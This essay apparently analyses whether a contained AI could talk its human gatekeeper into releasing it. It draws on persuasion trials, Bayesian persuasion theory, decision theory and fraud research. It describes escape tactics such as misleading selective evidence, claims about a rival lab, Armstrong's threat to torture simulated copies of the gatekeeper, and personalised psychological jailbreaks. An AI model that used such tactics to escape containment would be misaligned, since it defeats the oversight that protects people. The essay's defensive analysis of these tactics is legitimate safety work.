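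Persuading someone with accurate facts and evidence would be honest, not a jailbreak, but the AI's facts were often wrong. In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 trials, about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. In the debater trials, people's sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. A gatekeeper who gives in to many plausible but false claims may therefore feel well informed.

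Deliberate manipulation has had less consistent effects. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave the model a covert goal in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and in the other they told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

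In the policy conversations, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3% but didn't significantly change how many people it persuaded. In finance, the instruction made a difference on one of four measures. It helped on health, where only the manipulative version got more people to switch sides than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. These findings give little reason to think that current models have a general-purpose technique for controlling people, though a technique that fails on one subject or population may work on another.

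### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion doesn't always lead to an action, such as releasing an AI. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their two trials involved 14,779 people. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second.

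Surprisingly, effects on opinion had no detectable relationship to effects on action. Telling the model to supply information about the issue changed people's views most but produced the fewest additional signatures of any strategy in the second trial. Much of the research on AI persuasion measures only opinions, so it may be a bad guide to which systems could get a gatekeeper to act.

These trials are also somewhat reassuring about gatekeepers who are determined to keep an AI contained, because the AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. It was mostly getting sympathetic people to do something they hadn't got round to. That could still matter in a laboratory, where a staff member may privately feel sorry for the AI or believe that it should be free.

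AI can also persuade people to donate small sums. In the last of the debater trials' companion studies, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two shopping trials with 2,012 people, in which AI models steered customers towards sponsored products, largely without their noticing. Telling the model to persuade had a large effect, while simply placing the products in a chat instead of a list of search results made little difference.

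### Warnings and the passage of time

A gatekeeper would at least know that the AI is trying to get out. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested how much a warning helps in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that someone can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side of an issue. Without the notice, people moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's position. The notice reduced that movement by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%).

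In the second experiment, one group also learned exactly which position the AI would argue for. This protected people no more than the general notice did, which is a little discouraging for a gatekeeper whose main advantage is knowing the AI's goal. The warnings also left about half the effect in place. However, they were brief and gave people no particular reason to resist, because changing your mind about housing policy after a good argument isn't a failure. The shopping trials were even less encouraging, because labels modelled on ordinary advertising disclosures did too little to help people notice the persuasion.

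Experience with a persuader can partly substitute for a warning. In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues found that Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost around one point of compliance with each question. The decline came mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently seen through one of its false arguments, their overall compliance with it fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The human persuaders saw no such drop. A contained AI that people catch lying would presumably lose influence in the same way, so it has a reason to lie rarely and carefully.

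Spreading persuasion over weeks doesn't seem to help much either, at least in the one long trial of it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views about ten times as much, by 0.36.

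Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so. But even people whose habits gave it more openings were no more persuaded, and the group as a whole rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A contained AI with years of access to its keepers would have more time, and it could choose its own approach rather than the deliberately restrained one the researchers used.

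Most of the change in people's beliefs fades after the conversation. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the debater trials again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps if a gatekeeper has to confirm a release the following month, but not if a single decision during the conversation releases the AI permanently.

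### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

None of these trials gave people a firm rule, warned them that an AI would try to make them break it, and counted how many did, so their results are hard to apply to that situation.

Most participants had no reason to resist persuasion. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans have no settled view of it, and participants faced no consequences for moving a slider on a survey. A gatekeeper has decided beforehand and may face serious consequences for changing their mind. But conversation can weaken some strong beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. In the debater trials, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

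Averages are also the wrong measure for judging a guard. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved by 13 points, or that about one person in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other while nobody else moved. A political campaign might not care which happened, but the difference matters for containment because a release takes only one person who moves all the way. If each of 200 independent conversations carried a 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release would be about 87%.

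The quiz study comes closest to a gatekeeper's position in one respect, since its participants lost money whenever their partner misled them. But they often didn't know the answer, and the partner was helpful on many questions, so ignoring it would have lost them money too. A gatekeeper can refuse without knowing anything. The experiment in which Orchinik and Rand disclosed the AI's aim comes closer in that participants knew what the AI was trying to do, but they were free to agree with it.

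In a more direct test, researchers would pay people well to follow a simple rule, tell them the AI's goal, and let the AI talk to them. When *n* independent conversations produce no releases, the 95% upper limit on the release rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 conversations without a release. The result would apply only to the AI tested. The stakes would also have to stay low because, as Akbulut and colleagues note, researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment on people.

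## What a rational gatekeeper can be talked into

Probability theory limits how often anyone can talk a rational gatekeeper into a release, even though such a gatekeeper is open to evidence. The limit is the same for a superintelligence as for a dull speaker, but it depends on the gatekeeper judging the evidence correctly, which gets harder as the capability gap grows.

### The release threshold

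Take keeping the system contained as the baseline. Let *B* be the gain from releasing a safe system, *L* the loss from releasing an unsafe one, and *p* the gatekeeper's probability that this system is safe. The expected gain from release is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is positive only when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the release threshold. If releasing an unsafe system would do 999 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good (*L* = 999 and *B* = 1), the threshold is 0.999. If the harm and the good are equal, it is 0.5. The same calculation applies to a parole board, but with a much smaller *L*, so the board can reasonably release people when it is far less than 99.9% confident that they are safe.

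Both *B* and *L* depend on what would happen if the system stayed contained. Suppose the gatekeeper could find out for certain whether the system was safe by waiting a year, and would lose only 1% of the benefit. Releasing a safe system now rather than next year would then gain only 0.01, so the threshold for releasing it now would rise to about 0.99999.

The threshold can also fall. Suppose the system convinces the gatekeeper that a rival laboratory has an even chance of causing the same catastrophe, and that only releasing a safe system could prevent it. Keeping the system contained is then worth −499.5 on average. Compared with that, releasing a safe system gains 500.5 and releasing an unsafe one loses 499.5, so the threshold drops from 0.999 to just under 0.5.

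A system that can't convince the gatekeeper it is 99.9% safe might therefore do better by making claims about the outside world, such as a warning about a rival. The gatekeeper can check such claims with other people more easily than claims about the system's own motives.

### Why correct updating protects

Before a conversation, a gatekeeper doesn't know what probability of safety they will assign after it (their posterior). But if they update correctly, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, equals the probability they assign now (their prior). If they expected to become more confident on average, they should already be more confident.

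This is enough to cap a persuader's success. Suppose the prior is 0.3, the threshold is *t*, and the conversation brings the gatekeeper to the threshold or above it with probability *r*. Probabilities can't be negative, so the average posterior is at least *r* × *t*. That average must equal 0.3, so

*r* ≤ 0.3/*t*

With a threshold of 0.999, *r* is at most about 0.3003, so no speaker, however capable, can expect to win release from this gatekeeper more than about 30% of the time. The gatekeeper releases a system only when they are at least 99.9% sure it is safe, so the chance that they release an unsafe system is at most 0.3003 × 0.001, or about 0.0003.

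The limit stays the same even over years of daily conversation, because it applies to the chance that the gatekeeper's probability ever reaches the threshold. So the earlier example of 200 separate conversations, each with a 1% chance of release, can't describe a single gatekeeper who remembers them all and updates correctly. After hearing 199 failed attempts, such a gatekeeper takes them into account when judging the next one.

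The limit is tighter still for a system that really is unsafe. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good explains updating in terms of odds. The final odds on a hypothesis are the initial odds multiplied by a factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if it is false. A prior of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, and raising those odds to 999 to 1 takes evidence with a factor of 2,331.

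Good credits Alan Turing with discovering, in 1940 or 1941, that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. His example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die as from the fair one, so rolling a six gives a factor of 2 in favour of loading. Any other number gives a factor of 4/5. If the die is in fact fair, the average factor is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5, which is 1.

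Since factors can't be negative, evidence that favours a falsehood by 2,331 to 1 can turn up at most once in 2,331 times, so an unsafe system has at most a 1 in 2,331 chance of persuading this gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper starts with an overconfident prior of 0.9, the system needs a factor of only 111, and its maximum chance rises to 1 in 111.

### How much skill can add

Within these limits, a speaker can still gain by choosing what evidence the listener gets. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both think the probability of guilt is 0.3, and the judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses what investigation to run, but must report the result honestly.

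An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. She convicts 60% of all defendants this way, and half of those she convicts are innocent, even though she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and why the prosecutor picked this investigation.

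A contained system is in the prosecutor's position, but a gatekeeper with a high threshold is much harder to exploit than the judge. The table shows what an ideal persuader could achieve from a prior of 0.3.

| Harm of an unsafe release ÷ benefit of a safe one | Release threshold | Highest chance of release | Highest chance of releasing an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
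| 9 | 0.9 | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 30.3% | 0.3% |
| 999 | 0.999 | 30.03% | 0.03% |

With complete honesty, the gatekeeper would release the system 30% of the time in every row, because that is how often the system is safe. At a threshold of 0.999, perfect skill in selecting evidence adds only 0.03 percentage points.

The persuader can still leave the gatekeeper with no expected gain from the conversation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that when the judge convicts, the prosecutor's best strategy leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. An ideal persuader would likewise raise the gatekeeper's confidence only to the threshold for release. The expected benefit from releasing safe systems, 0.3 × 1, would then equal the expected harm from releasing unsafe ones, about 0.0003 × 999. The gatekeeper would gain nothing from this skilfully chosen evidence, whereas honest evidence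 would have been worth 0.3.

The prosecutor can't lie about the result, but being able to lie doesn't help a contained system. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a speaker gains at least as much in their model as under any other rules of communication, including those that allow free lying. A correct updater knows that the speaker may be lying and discounts the message accordingly, so the ability to lie mostly makes a speaker less believable.

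In the LessWrong question *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether this model could help people learn from an AI while limiting the risk that it persuades them. Eric Neyman replied that the bigger challenge is getting the AI to tell the truth, which the model assumes. That is a problem for anyone who wants useful answers, but the result about lying means it doesn't raise the cap on release. Charlie Steiner raised the more damaging objection that a real AI might be able to make the judge do something other than Bayesian updating.

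### Whether listening can hurt

A gatekeeper with a 30% chance of being persuaded might wonder whether to listen at all. Good proved in 1967 that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea through Leonard Savage's 1954 work to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

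In the proof, someone who decides without the evidence must pick a single act to cover every result the evidence might have shown, while someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result. The second person could still pick the same act every time, so being able to vary it can't leave them worse off in expectation.

Suppose an inspection passes every safe system and one in 10,000 unsafe ones. Without the inspection, a gatekeeper who thinks the system has a 0.3 probability of being safe keeps it in, for an expected gain of zero. After a pass, they raise that probability to about 0.9998, which is above the threshold, so they release the system. Using the inspection therefore gives them an expected gain of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.0001 × 999, or about 0.23. If the inspection instead passed one in 1,000 unsafe systems, a pass would raise the probability only to about 0.998, which is below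 the threshold. They would keep the system in whatever the result, and their expected gain would still be zero.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that even this theorem has exceptions. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand may point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to three neighbouring positions, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. At every other position, too, the viewer becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. Someone offered two 60-cent bets, one returning a dollar if the number is even and the other if it is odd, will buy the losing bet every time after looking.

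The example depends on the viewer being unable to tell exactly what they learned from the glance, and philosophers dispute whether that can happen. If it can, gatekeepers have a problem, because someone who leaves a long conversation with a vague impression that the system was sincere may be unsure what evidence they have. A more capable mind might be better at predicting which way that evidence will push them.

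Good's theorem also assumes that looking carries no penalty and doesn't change the outcomes. Wheeler describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions all involve some hidden penalty for learning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives one that seems harder to explain away. A reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if it expects you to look out of the window to check for rain, and $2 in a white box if it doesn't. You start out thinking the two predictions are equally likely.

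If you don't look, you take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If you look, the predictor probably expected you to look, so you take the black box. But looking didn't change what was already in the boxes, so before you looked, the black box was worth only 50 cents to you. (This reasoning uses causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause.) A contained system that can predict its gatekeeper might likewise prepare different things for people who will listen and people who won't, in which case listening is no longer just a way of gathering evidence.

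### When the gatekeeper misjudges the evidence

The limits derived above are correct only if the gatekeeper is right about how often safe and unsafe systems would produce the evidence. The inspection discussed earlier supposedly passes one unsafe system in 10,000. If an unsafe system found a way to pass every time, the gatekeeper would still think a pass favours safety by 10,000 to 1. Their odds that the system is safe would rise from 3:7 to about 4,286:1, a probability of about 0.9998, and they would release it.

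The gatekeeper applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step but uses the wrong Bayes factor. Safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, so the true factor is 1 and the probability should have stayed at 0.3. As a result, the gatekeeper now releases every unsafe system. The gatekeeper expects this policy to gain 0.23 on average, but it loses about 699.

A much smaller error would be enough. The policy's expected gains equal its expected losses when the inspection passes one unsafe system in 2,331. If a gatekeeper believes the rate is one in 10,000 and the true rate is more than about four times that, the policy loses more than it gains on average. People rarely know how often very unusual events happen to within a factor of four, and here they would have to estimate what a mind more capable than their own could do.

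The capability gap matters because a more capable speaker can find evidence that looks much stronger than it is, even though it can't change how evidence should combine with a prior. An example might be a long mathematical proof of safety with one flaw on page 400. Bayesian theory usually assumes a reasoner who sees all the logical consequences of what they know and would spot the flaw immediately, but no human gatekeeper can do that.

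True statements can mislead a gatekeeper just as badly. Suppose someone throws a fair die 60 times, gets ten sixes, and truthfully reports only the sixes. A listener who treats these as the only throws counts each six as doubling the odds that the die is loaded, and concludes that the evidence favours a loaded die by 1,024 to 1. All 60 throws together favour a fair die by about 68 to 1. The listener needed to ask how likely a speaker who reports only sixes was to have ten to report. Ahmed and Salow mention earlier work by John Geanakoplos that lists taking a signal at face value, forgetfulness and wishful thinking among the errors that make Good's theorem fail.

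A gatekeeper who updates correctly wouldn't be impressed by a long list of claims from a speaker who could always produce another. The persuasion trials described earlier suggest that people do make this mistake, since persuasion rose with the number of factual claims.

A gatekeeper who knows about this weakness can allow for it. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that an unsafe system could fake the inspection result at will. The probability that an unsafe system passes is then about 1.01%, not 0.01%, so a safe system is only about 99 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. If the gatekeeper starts with a 0.3 probability that the system is safe, a pass raises it to 0.977, well short of the threshold. They would release the system only if they thought the chance that it could fake the result was less than about one in 3,000.

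A gatekeeper should discount purely verbal evidence much more heavily, because an unsafe superintelligence could presumably imitate a safe one almost perfectly. If an unsafe system would give a reassurance nine-tenths as often as a safe one, hearing it raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.3 to only about 0.32. So a wider capability gap makes the system's words less persuasive to a gatekeeper who reasons correctly. This disadvantages a safe system, because an unsafe one could say all the same things. To earn its release honestly, a safe system would need evidence that doesn't depend on its word, such as tests it can't influence or a proof that an independent checker can verify.

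### A threat against copies of the gatekeeper

So far the system has tried to change what the gatekeeper believes about its safety. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes this kind of persuasion, which works by providing information, from influence through incentives, such as payments and threats of violence. A threat can make release attractive even to a gatekeeper who is certain that the system is unsafe, so the limit on persuasion does not directly protect against threats.

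In 2010, Stuart Armstrong described a threat that an AI could make after failing to persuade its gatekeeper. The AI says that unless it is let out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of the gatekeeper. Each copy will relive the conversation, starting from the gatekeeper's situation five minutes ago, and the AI will inflict a thousand subjective years of torture on any copy that refuses to release it. The AI then asks how certain the gatekeeper is of being outside the box.

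The last question turns a threat against other beings into a threat against the listener. If the copies exist, each remembers arriving at work that morning and believes it is the original. A listener who can't tell whether they are the original or a copy has to consider that they may be about to suffer for refusing.

The philosopher Adam Elga had already analysed a similar threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, safe on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. It has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of his base, whose experiences match his exactly, and it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

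Elga's argument for equal probabilities uses a coin. Researchers copy a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. They copy him however it lands. When Al wakes up, learning that he is the original shouldn't change his 10% probability of heads. Elga argues that it should also stay at 10% if Al learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the copy. Both can be true only if "tails and original" is exactly as likely as "tails and copy". A similar step shows the same for heads.

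If we apply this to the gatekeeper and assume that a million copies certainly exist, the gatekeeper's chance of being the original is about one in a million. We also assume that torturing one copy does harm *T* and that the system is unsafe, so a real release does harm *L*. According to causal decision theory, a copy that agrees to release the AI saves itself and does no harm outside, because it has no real lock to open. The gatekeeper should therefore yield unless *L* is more than a million times *T*.

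The answer changes a great deal if the gatekeeper doubts that the copies exist. If the chance that they do is one in 1,000, the gatekeeper's chance of being a copy is at most about one in 1,000, however many copies the AI says it has made. The gatekeeper should then yield only if *T* is at least 999 times as bad as *L*. This assumes that the copies are no more likely to exist if the AI claims to have made more of them, an assumption that philosophers dispute.

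### What the replies assume

Many readers replied to Armstrong that an AI with only a text terminal couldn't know enough to copy them. Their reply assumes that conversation and background data reveal too little about a person, and Bostrom's peptide example gives some reason to doubt that. Another difficulty with the reply is that a person the AI had invented would also believe in their own past. Elga avoids this difficulty by assuming that nobody can make up memories from scratch. His principle compares only people whose experiences are indistinguishable, so it doesn't give the probability a gatekeeper should assign to being an invented person.

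Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects Elga's equal probabilities. He argues that Elga confuses uncertainty with risk: having no reason to favour either possibility is different from knowing that the odds are even. He also imagines infinitely many duplicates with serial numbers. If each number must be equally likely, each has probability zero, although the probabilities should add up to one. Weatherson admits that this paradox isn't conclusive. Without the equal probabilities, a gatekeeper needn't think that they are probably a copy, but they may still think it possible, and even a small chance of a thousand years of torture is frightening.

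Another reply is that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat. Once the gatekeeper has refused, torturing copies would use computing power without getting the AI released. This assumes that the AI can't bind itself in advance, doesn't want a reputation for keeping its word, and doesn't enjoy the torture. If the AI could bind itself, it might offer to let the gatekeeper verify the commitment by inspecting its code, but a gatekeeper who would be better off if the AI couldn't commit has little reason to look. Armstrong removed this option by asking readers also to consider an AI they know to be trustworthy because of how it was designed.

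Elga was uncomfortable with his conclusion because Dr. Evil could fight back. Dr. Evil could install hundreds of brains in his base, each with experiences matching his own, and arrange for them to be tortured if they surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions, in what Elga calls a "brain race". The replies to Armstrong include a kinder version of this defence, in which the gatekeeper resolves that people will one day use a friendly superintelligence to create far more copies than the boxed AI could, and reward every copy that refuses. This works only if the gatekeeper trusts people in the future to keep the promise and to outdo the AI.

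One could also question whether the copies and the original make separate choices. They reason identically, so if one yields, they all do, including the original who can open the lock. On this view, yielding brings about the loss *L* for certain, not with a probability of one in a million. The gatekeeper then has to compare *L* with their own torture, which makes it far easier to refuse. This argument works only if a decision should take account of what identical reasoners will do, which causal decision theory denies. It also doesn't settle the matter for someone who cares about every copy as much as about themselves. A million copies each tortured for a thousand years would suffer a billion years of torture in total, which could outweigh even a terrible loss outside.

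A policy of never yielding to threats can keep the AI from making the threat at all. An AI that can simulate its gatekeeper perfectly can see whether the gatekeeper would give in. If the gatekeeper wouldn't, the threat gains nothing and risks getting the AI shut down, so an AI trying to get out won't make it. Only a gatekeeper who would yield should therefore expect the threat and the loss *L*. Decision theories that evaluate whole policies, such as updateless decision theory, support refusing, although nobody had a complete derivation of this result when Armstrong posed the problem.

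The policy of refusing depends on the AI predicting accurately and making threats only when it expects them to work. Suppose it mistakes a firm gatekeeper for a weak one with probability *e*, and then carries out torture as bad as *X*. Refusing has an expected harm of *eX* and yielding has a harm of *L*, so refusing is better as long as *eX* is less than *L*. Because *X* includes billions of years of torture, the errors would have to be rare.

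The gatekeeper also needs to tell a threat from an offer. If an AI tortures copies because it enjoys it, and offers to stop in return for something, accepting might leave both sides better off. If it started only to have something to trade, accepting encourages more torture. The difference is whether the AI would have tortured the copies even if nobody could ever give in. The gatekeeper has to infer this from the AI's behaviour, and the AI may be good at hiding its motives.

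The threat is evidence about those motives. If an unsafe system is a thousand times as likely as a safe one to make the threat, a gatekeeper who initially put the probability of safety at 0.3 should lower that to about 0.0004. Yielding would then mean giving almost unlimited power to a system that has just shown it is willing to torture, with no assurance that it will spare anyone once it is out. A gatekeeper who expects the system to torture people anyway has little to gain by yielding. The argument is weaker for a gatekeeper who thinks the system will keep its promise.

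Finally, an AI might commit itself to carrying out its threats against everyone, including people who never yield. A policy of refusal wouldn't deter such an AI, and refusing would harm both sides. Each side therefore wants to commit first and let the other know. A laboratory can adopt its policy before it switches the system on, but it also needs staff who would keep to the policy after hearing the threat.

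## Whether an irrational gatekeeper is harder to move

The online essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* recommends that laboratories look for gatekeepers among people who don't respond to argument. It treats Tolkien's Ring as a hostile AI that is cleverer than its bearers but can act only through them. The Ring offers each bearer something suited to that person, and even the wisest characters expect to give in eventually. It offers the gardener Sam an army and a garden the size of a country. Sam refuses because he wants only a small garden that he can dig himself, suspects a trick, and has a duty to his friend.

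The essay concludes that AI safety researchers are the wrong people to guard a boxed AI. They think a lot about strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear a good argument, which is "worse than useless" against something smarter than they are. The essay prefers people with a simple morality who don't reflect much on their beliefs. Prison guards or spies might be better still, if their employers have trained or selected them to ignore new arguments. (Sam resists because Tolkien wrote him that way, so the story illustrates the idea without supporting it.)

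### Why a stubborn gatekeeper would take a jailbreak

A flawless proof of safety has no effect on a stubborn gatekeeper. To get this person to release it, the system would need a jailbreak in the strict sense, an input that acts on their psychology and bypasses their judgement.

Finding a jailbreak for a human gatekeeper is much harder than being persuasive. To shift average opinion, a persuader can use whatever works on most people, and the AI systems in the persuasion trials did so while knowing little about the individuals. But a jailbreak has to work on one particular person, whom the laboratory may have chosen because the usual methods fail on them. The system might need to know what this person fears, whom they love and how they behave when exhausted. Much of that may never have been written down, and the gatekeeper doesn't have to reveal it.

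People who jailbreak chatbots have an easier job than a contained system trying to persuade its gatekeeper. They can try thousands of prompts, start again after each failure, and in some cases practise on their own copy of the model. The contained system can't start again, because its gatekeeper will remember the failed attempts.

There may also be no such input to find. Some inputs do bypass human judgement, such as the flashing lights that cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. But releasing the AI takes a deliberate series of actions, and no input is known to trigger those in the same way.

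Yudkowsky wrote the 2002 rules so that a gatekeeper could be as unreasonable as this. They allow "illogic", "simple refusal to be convinced" and dropping out of character. The rules for the AI's player reflect what Yudkowsky called a "very strong claim", that a transhuman can "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Taking over a mind is more than winning an argument with it, so a stubborn gatekeeper doesn't refute the claim. For the same reason, the claim needs evidence beyond an ability to win arguments.

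Tuxedage, who has won as the AI, advises gatekeepers to commit beforehand to refusing release, no matter what happens. He also tells them to ask their own questions and give half-hearted replies to difficult ones, because "illogic is on your side". A gatekeeper who never states a position gives the AI nothing to refute, and Tuxedage warns that the more gatekeepers defend their position, the more the AI will corner them.

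### Manipulation that needs no argument

The opposing argument is that people who ignore good reasons may still respond to flattery, fear, loyalty or tiredness. Even prison guards and spies sometimes do. Intelligence services often use the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego, to summarize why their own officers betray them. Of these, only ideology has much to do with argument. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a maximum-security prison in New York State with tools smuggled in by an employee who had become attached to them. Such escapes are rare, but the people who bring them about have only human skill.

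Cults can recruit people whose work requires careful reasoning. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists and a heart surgeon among its members. But recruiters can usually choose whom to approach and drop anyone who resists, while a contained system has to deal with the gatekeeper it gets.

Fraud shows that some manipulation depends little on the quality of the pitch. *Mental States*, a study of scams based on 18 interviews, sorted the influences on victims into five groups. Three of these, psychological traits, past experience and motives, existed before the fraud began, while the fraudsters reinforced the other two, cognitive biases and emotional imbalance, as it went on. One motive was to avoid wasting time, and one victim preferred making a little money to doing nothing. A gatekeeper on a long, quiet shift might be open to conversation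 for much the same reason.

According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, people are generally more likely to believe misinformation when it comes from their own group or when believing it would make them happy. A guard whom the laboratory chose for obedience may be impossible to argue with but still act on a forged order.

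People who are indifferent to argument may even be easier to manipulate. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* describes research on people with a low "need for understanding", who put less effort into examining evidence. They were less likely to tell strong messages from weak ones and less affected by the quality of an argument, but more persuaded by an impressive message. A gatekeeper like this would be easier to move with an impressive message than with a sound argument.

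The same article reports that people with a low need for understanding examined evidence more closely when they thought the source was unreliable. Fraudsters avoid this scrutiny by impersonating trusted sources. A contained system can't easily do that, because the gatekeeper knows what is at the other end of the channel. This protection might weaken if the system gives friendly and accurate answers for several years.

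Few people stay stubborn when the stakes are high enough. Bank managers with no sympathy for robbers have opened vaults because someone was holding their families hostage. Some readers of the Tolkien essay objected to its comparison with prisons for this reason. Prisoners can offer or threaten very little, one wrote, but a superintelligence might be able to offer a cure for the guard's dying child. Sam was hard to tempt because he could get what he wanted without the Ring, but most people want at least some things that a superintelligence could improve on.

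Another reader pointed out that someone who released a real AI might face disgrace or arrest, as a disloyal jailer does. In the role-plays, the AI's player can invent a history in which nobody would punish the gatekeeper. Fear of punishment would give a real guard an extra reason to refuse, so the role-plays may somewhat overstate how easily real guards could be persuaded.

### Who resists manipulation

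Most research on misinformation and fraud finds that unreflective people are easier to fool in everyday life, which suggests they would not make safer guards.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. People got about 68% right. The paper estimated people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones separately from their readiness to call any headline true. The average ability was 1.19, where zero would mean guessing. People who scored higher on analytical thinking were clearly better at telling them apart, with a coefficient of 0.66 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.81). The coefficient for education was 0.07, which was not distinguishable from zero, so a laboratory that hired gatekeepers for their degrees would gain little protection of this kind.

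The measure of analytical thinking was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people are tempted to say 10. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, a review, links low scores to gullibility and says that high scorers are more inclined to check whether information is authentic.

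Open-mindedness also seems to help, which counts against the idea that it makes someone a poor guard. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, tested 15 traits in two studies, one on political claims and the other on claims about COVID-19 vaccines. In both, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection or on actively open-minded thinking were better at telling true claims from false ones. Actively open-minded thinking includes a willingness to accept evidence against one's favoured beliefs.

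Studies of scams among older people point roughly the same way:

- In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, a one-unit advantage in overall cognition went with a reduction of 0.37 in the susceptibility score, about the same as being 22 years younger. The effect of education fell by more than half, and was no longer significant, once the analysis included cognition.
- Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, surveyed 151 Canadians aged 60 to 90. Fraud victims reported lower cognitive ability and conscientiousness than other people, but were no more trusting. Some may have rated their abilities lower because someone had defrauded them.
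- *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* found an exception. Among older adults whose cognition had declined, those with better cognitive function were more vulnerable to scams. The paper suggests that people with more severe decline may have trouble understanding the situation.

The exception fits the case for a stubborn gatekeeper better than the other results do. A victim has to understand a scam well enough to act on it, so someone can be safe because they recognize the scam or because they don't understand it. Nobody may be able to recognize a superintelligence's deception. Good reasoners could then lose the advantage they have in these studies, because they rely on noticing differences between true and false messages, and a capable enough deceiver might remove those differences.

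Reasoning ability can also work against a gatekeeper who hopes the system is safe. Sultan and colleagues found that people were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their politics, and that more analytical people showed this tendency more strongly. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a review, similarly reports that judging information by whether it confirms existing beliefs predicts susceptibility more strongly than numeracy or cognitive reflection does. This counts against choosing the researchers who built the system as its gatekeepers, however clever they are, because they probably hope it works.

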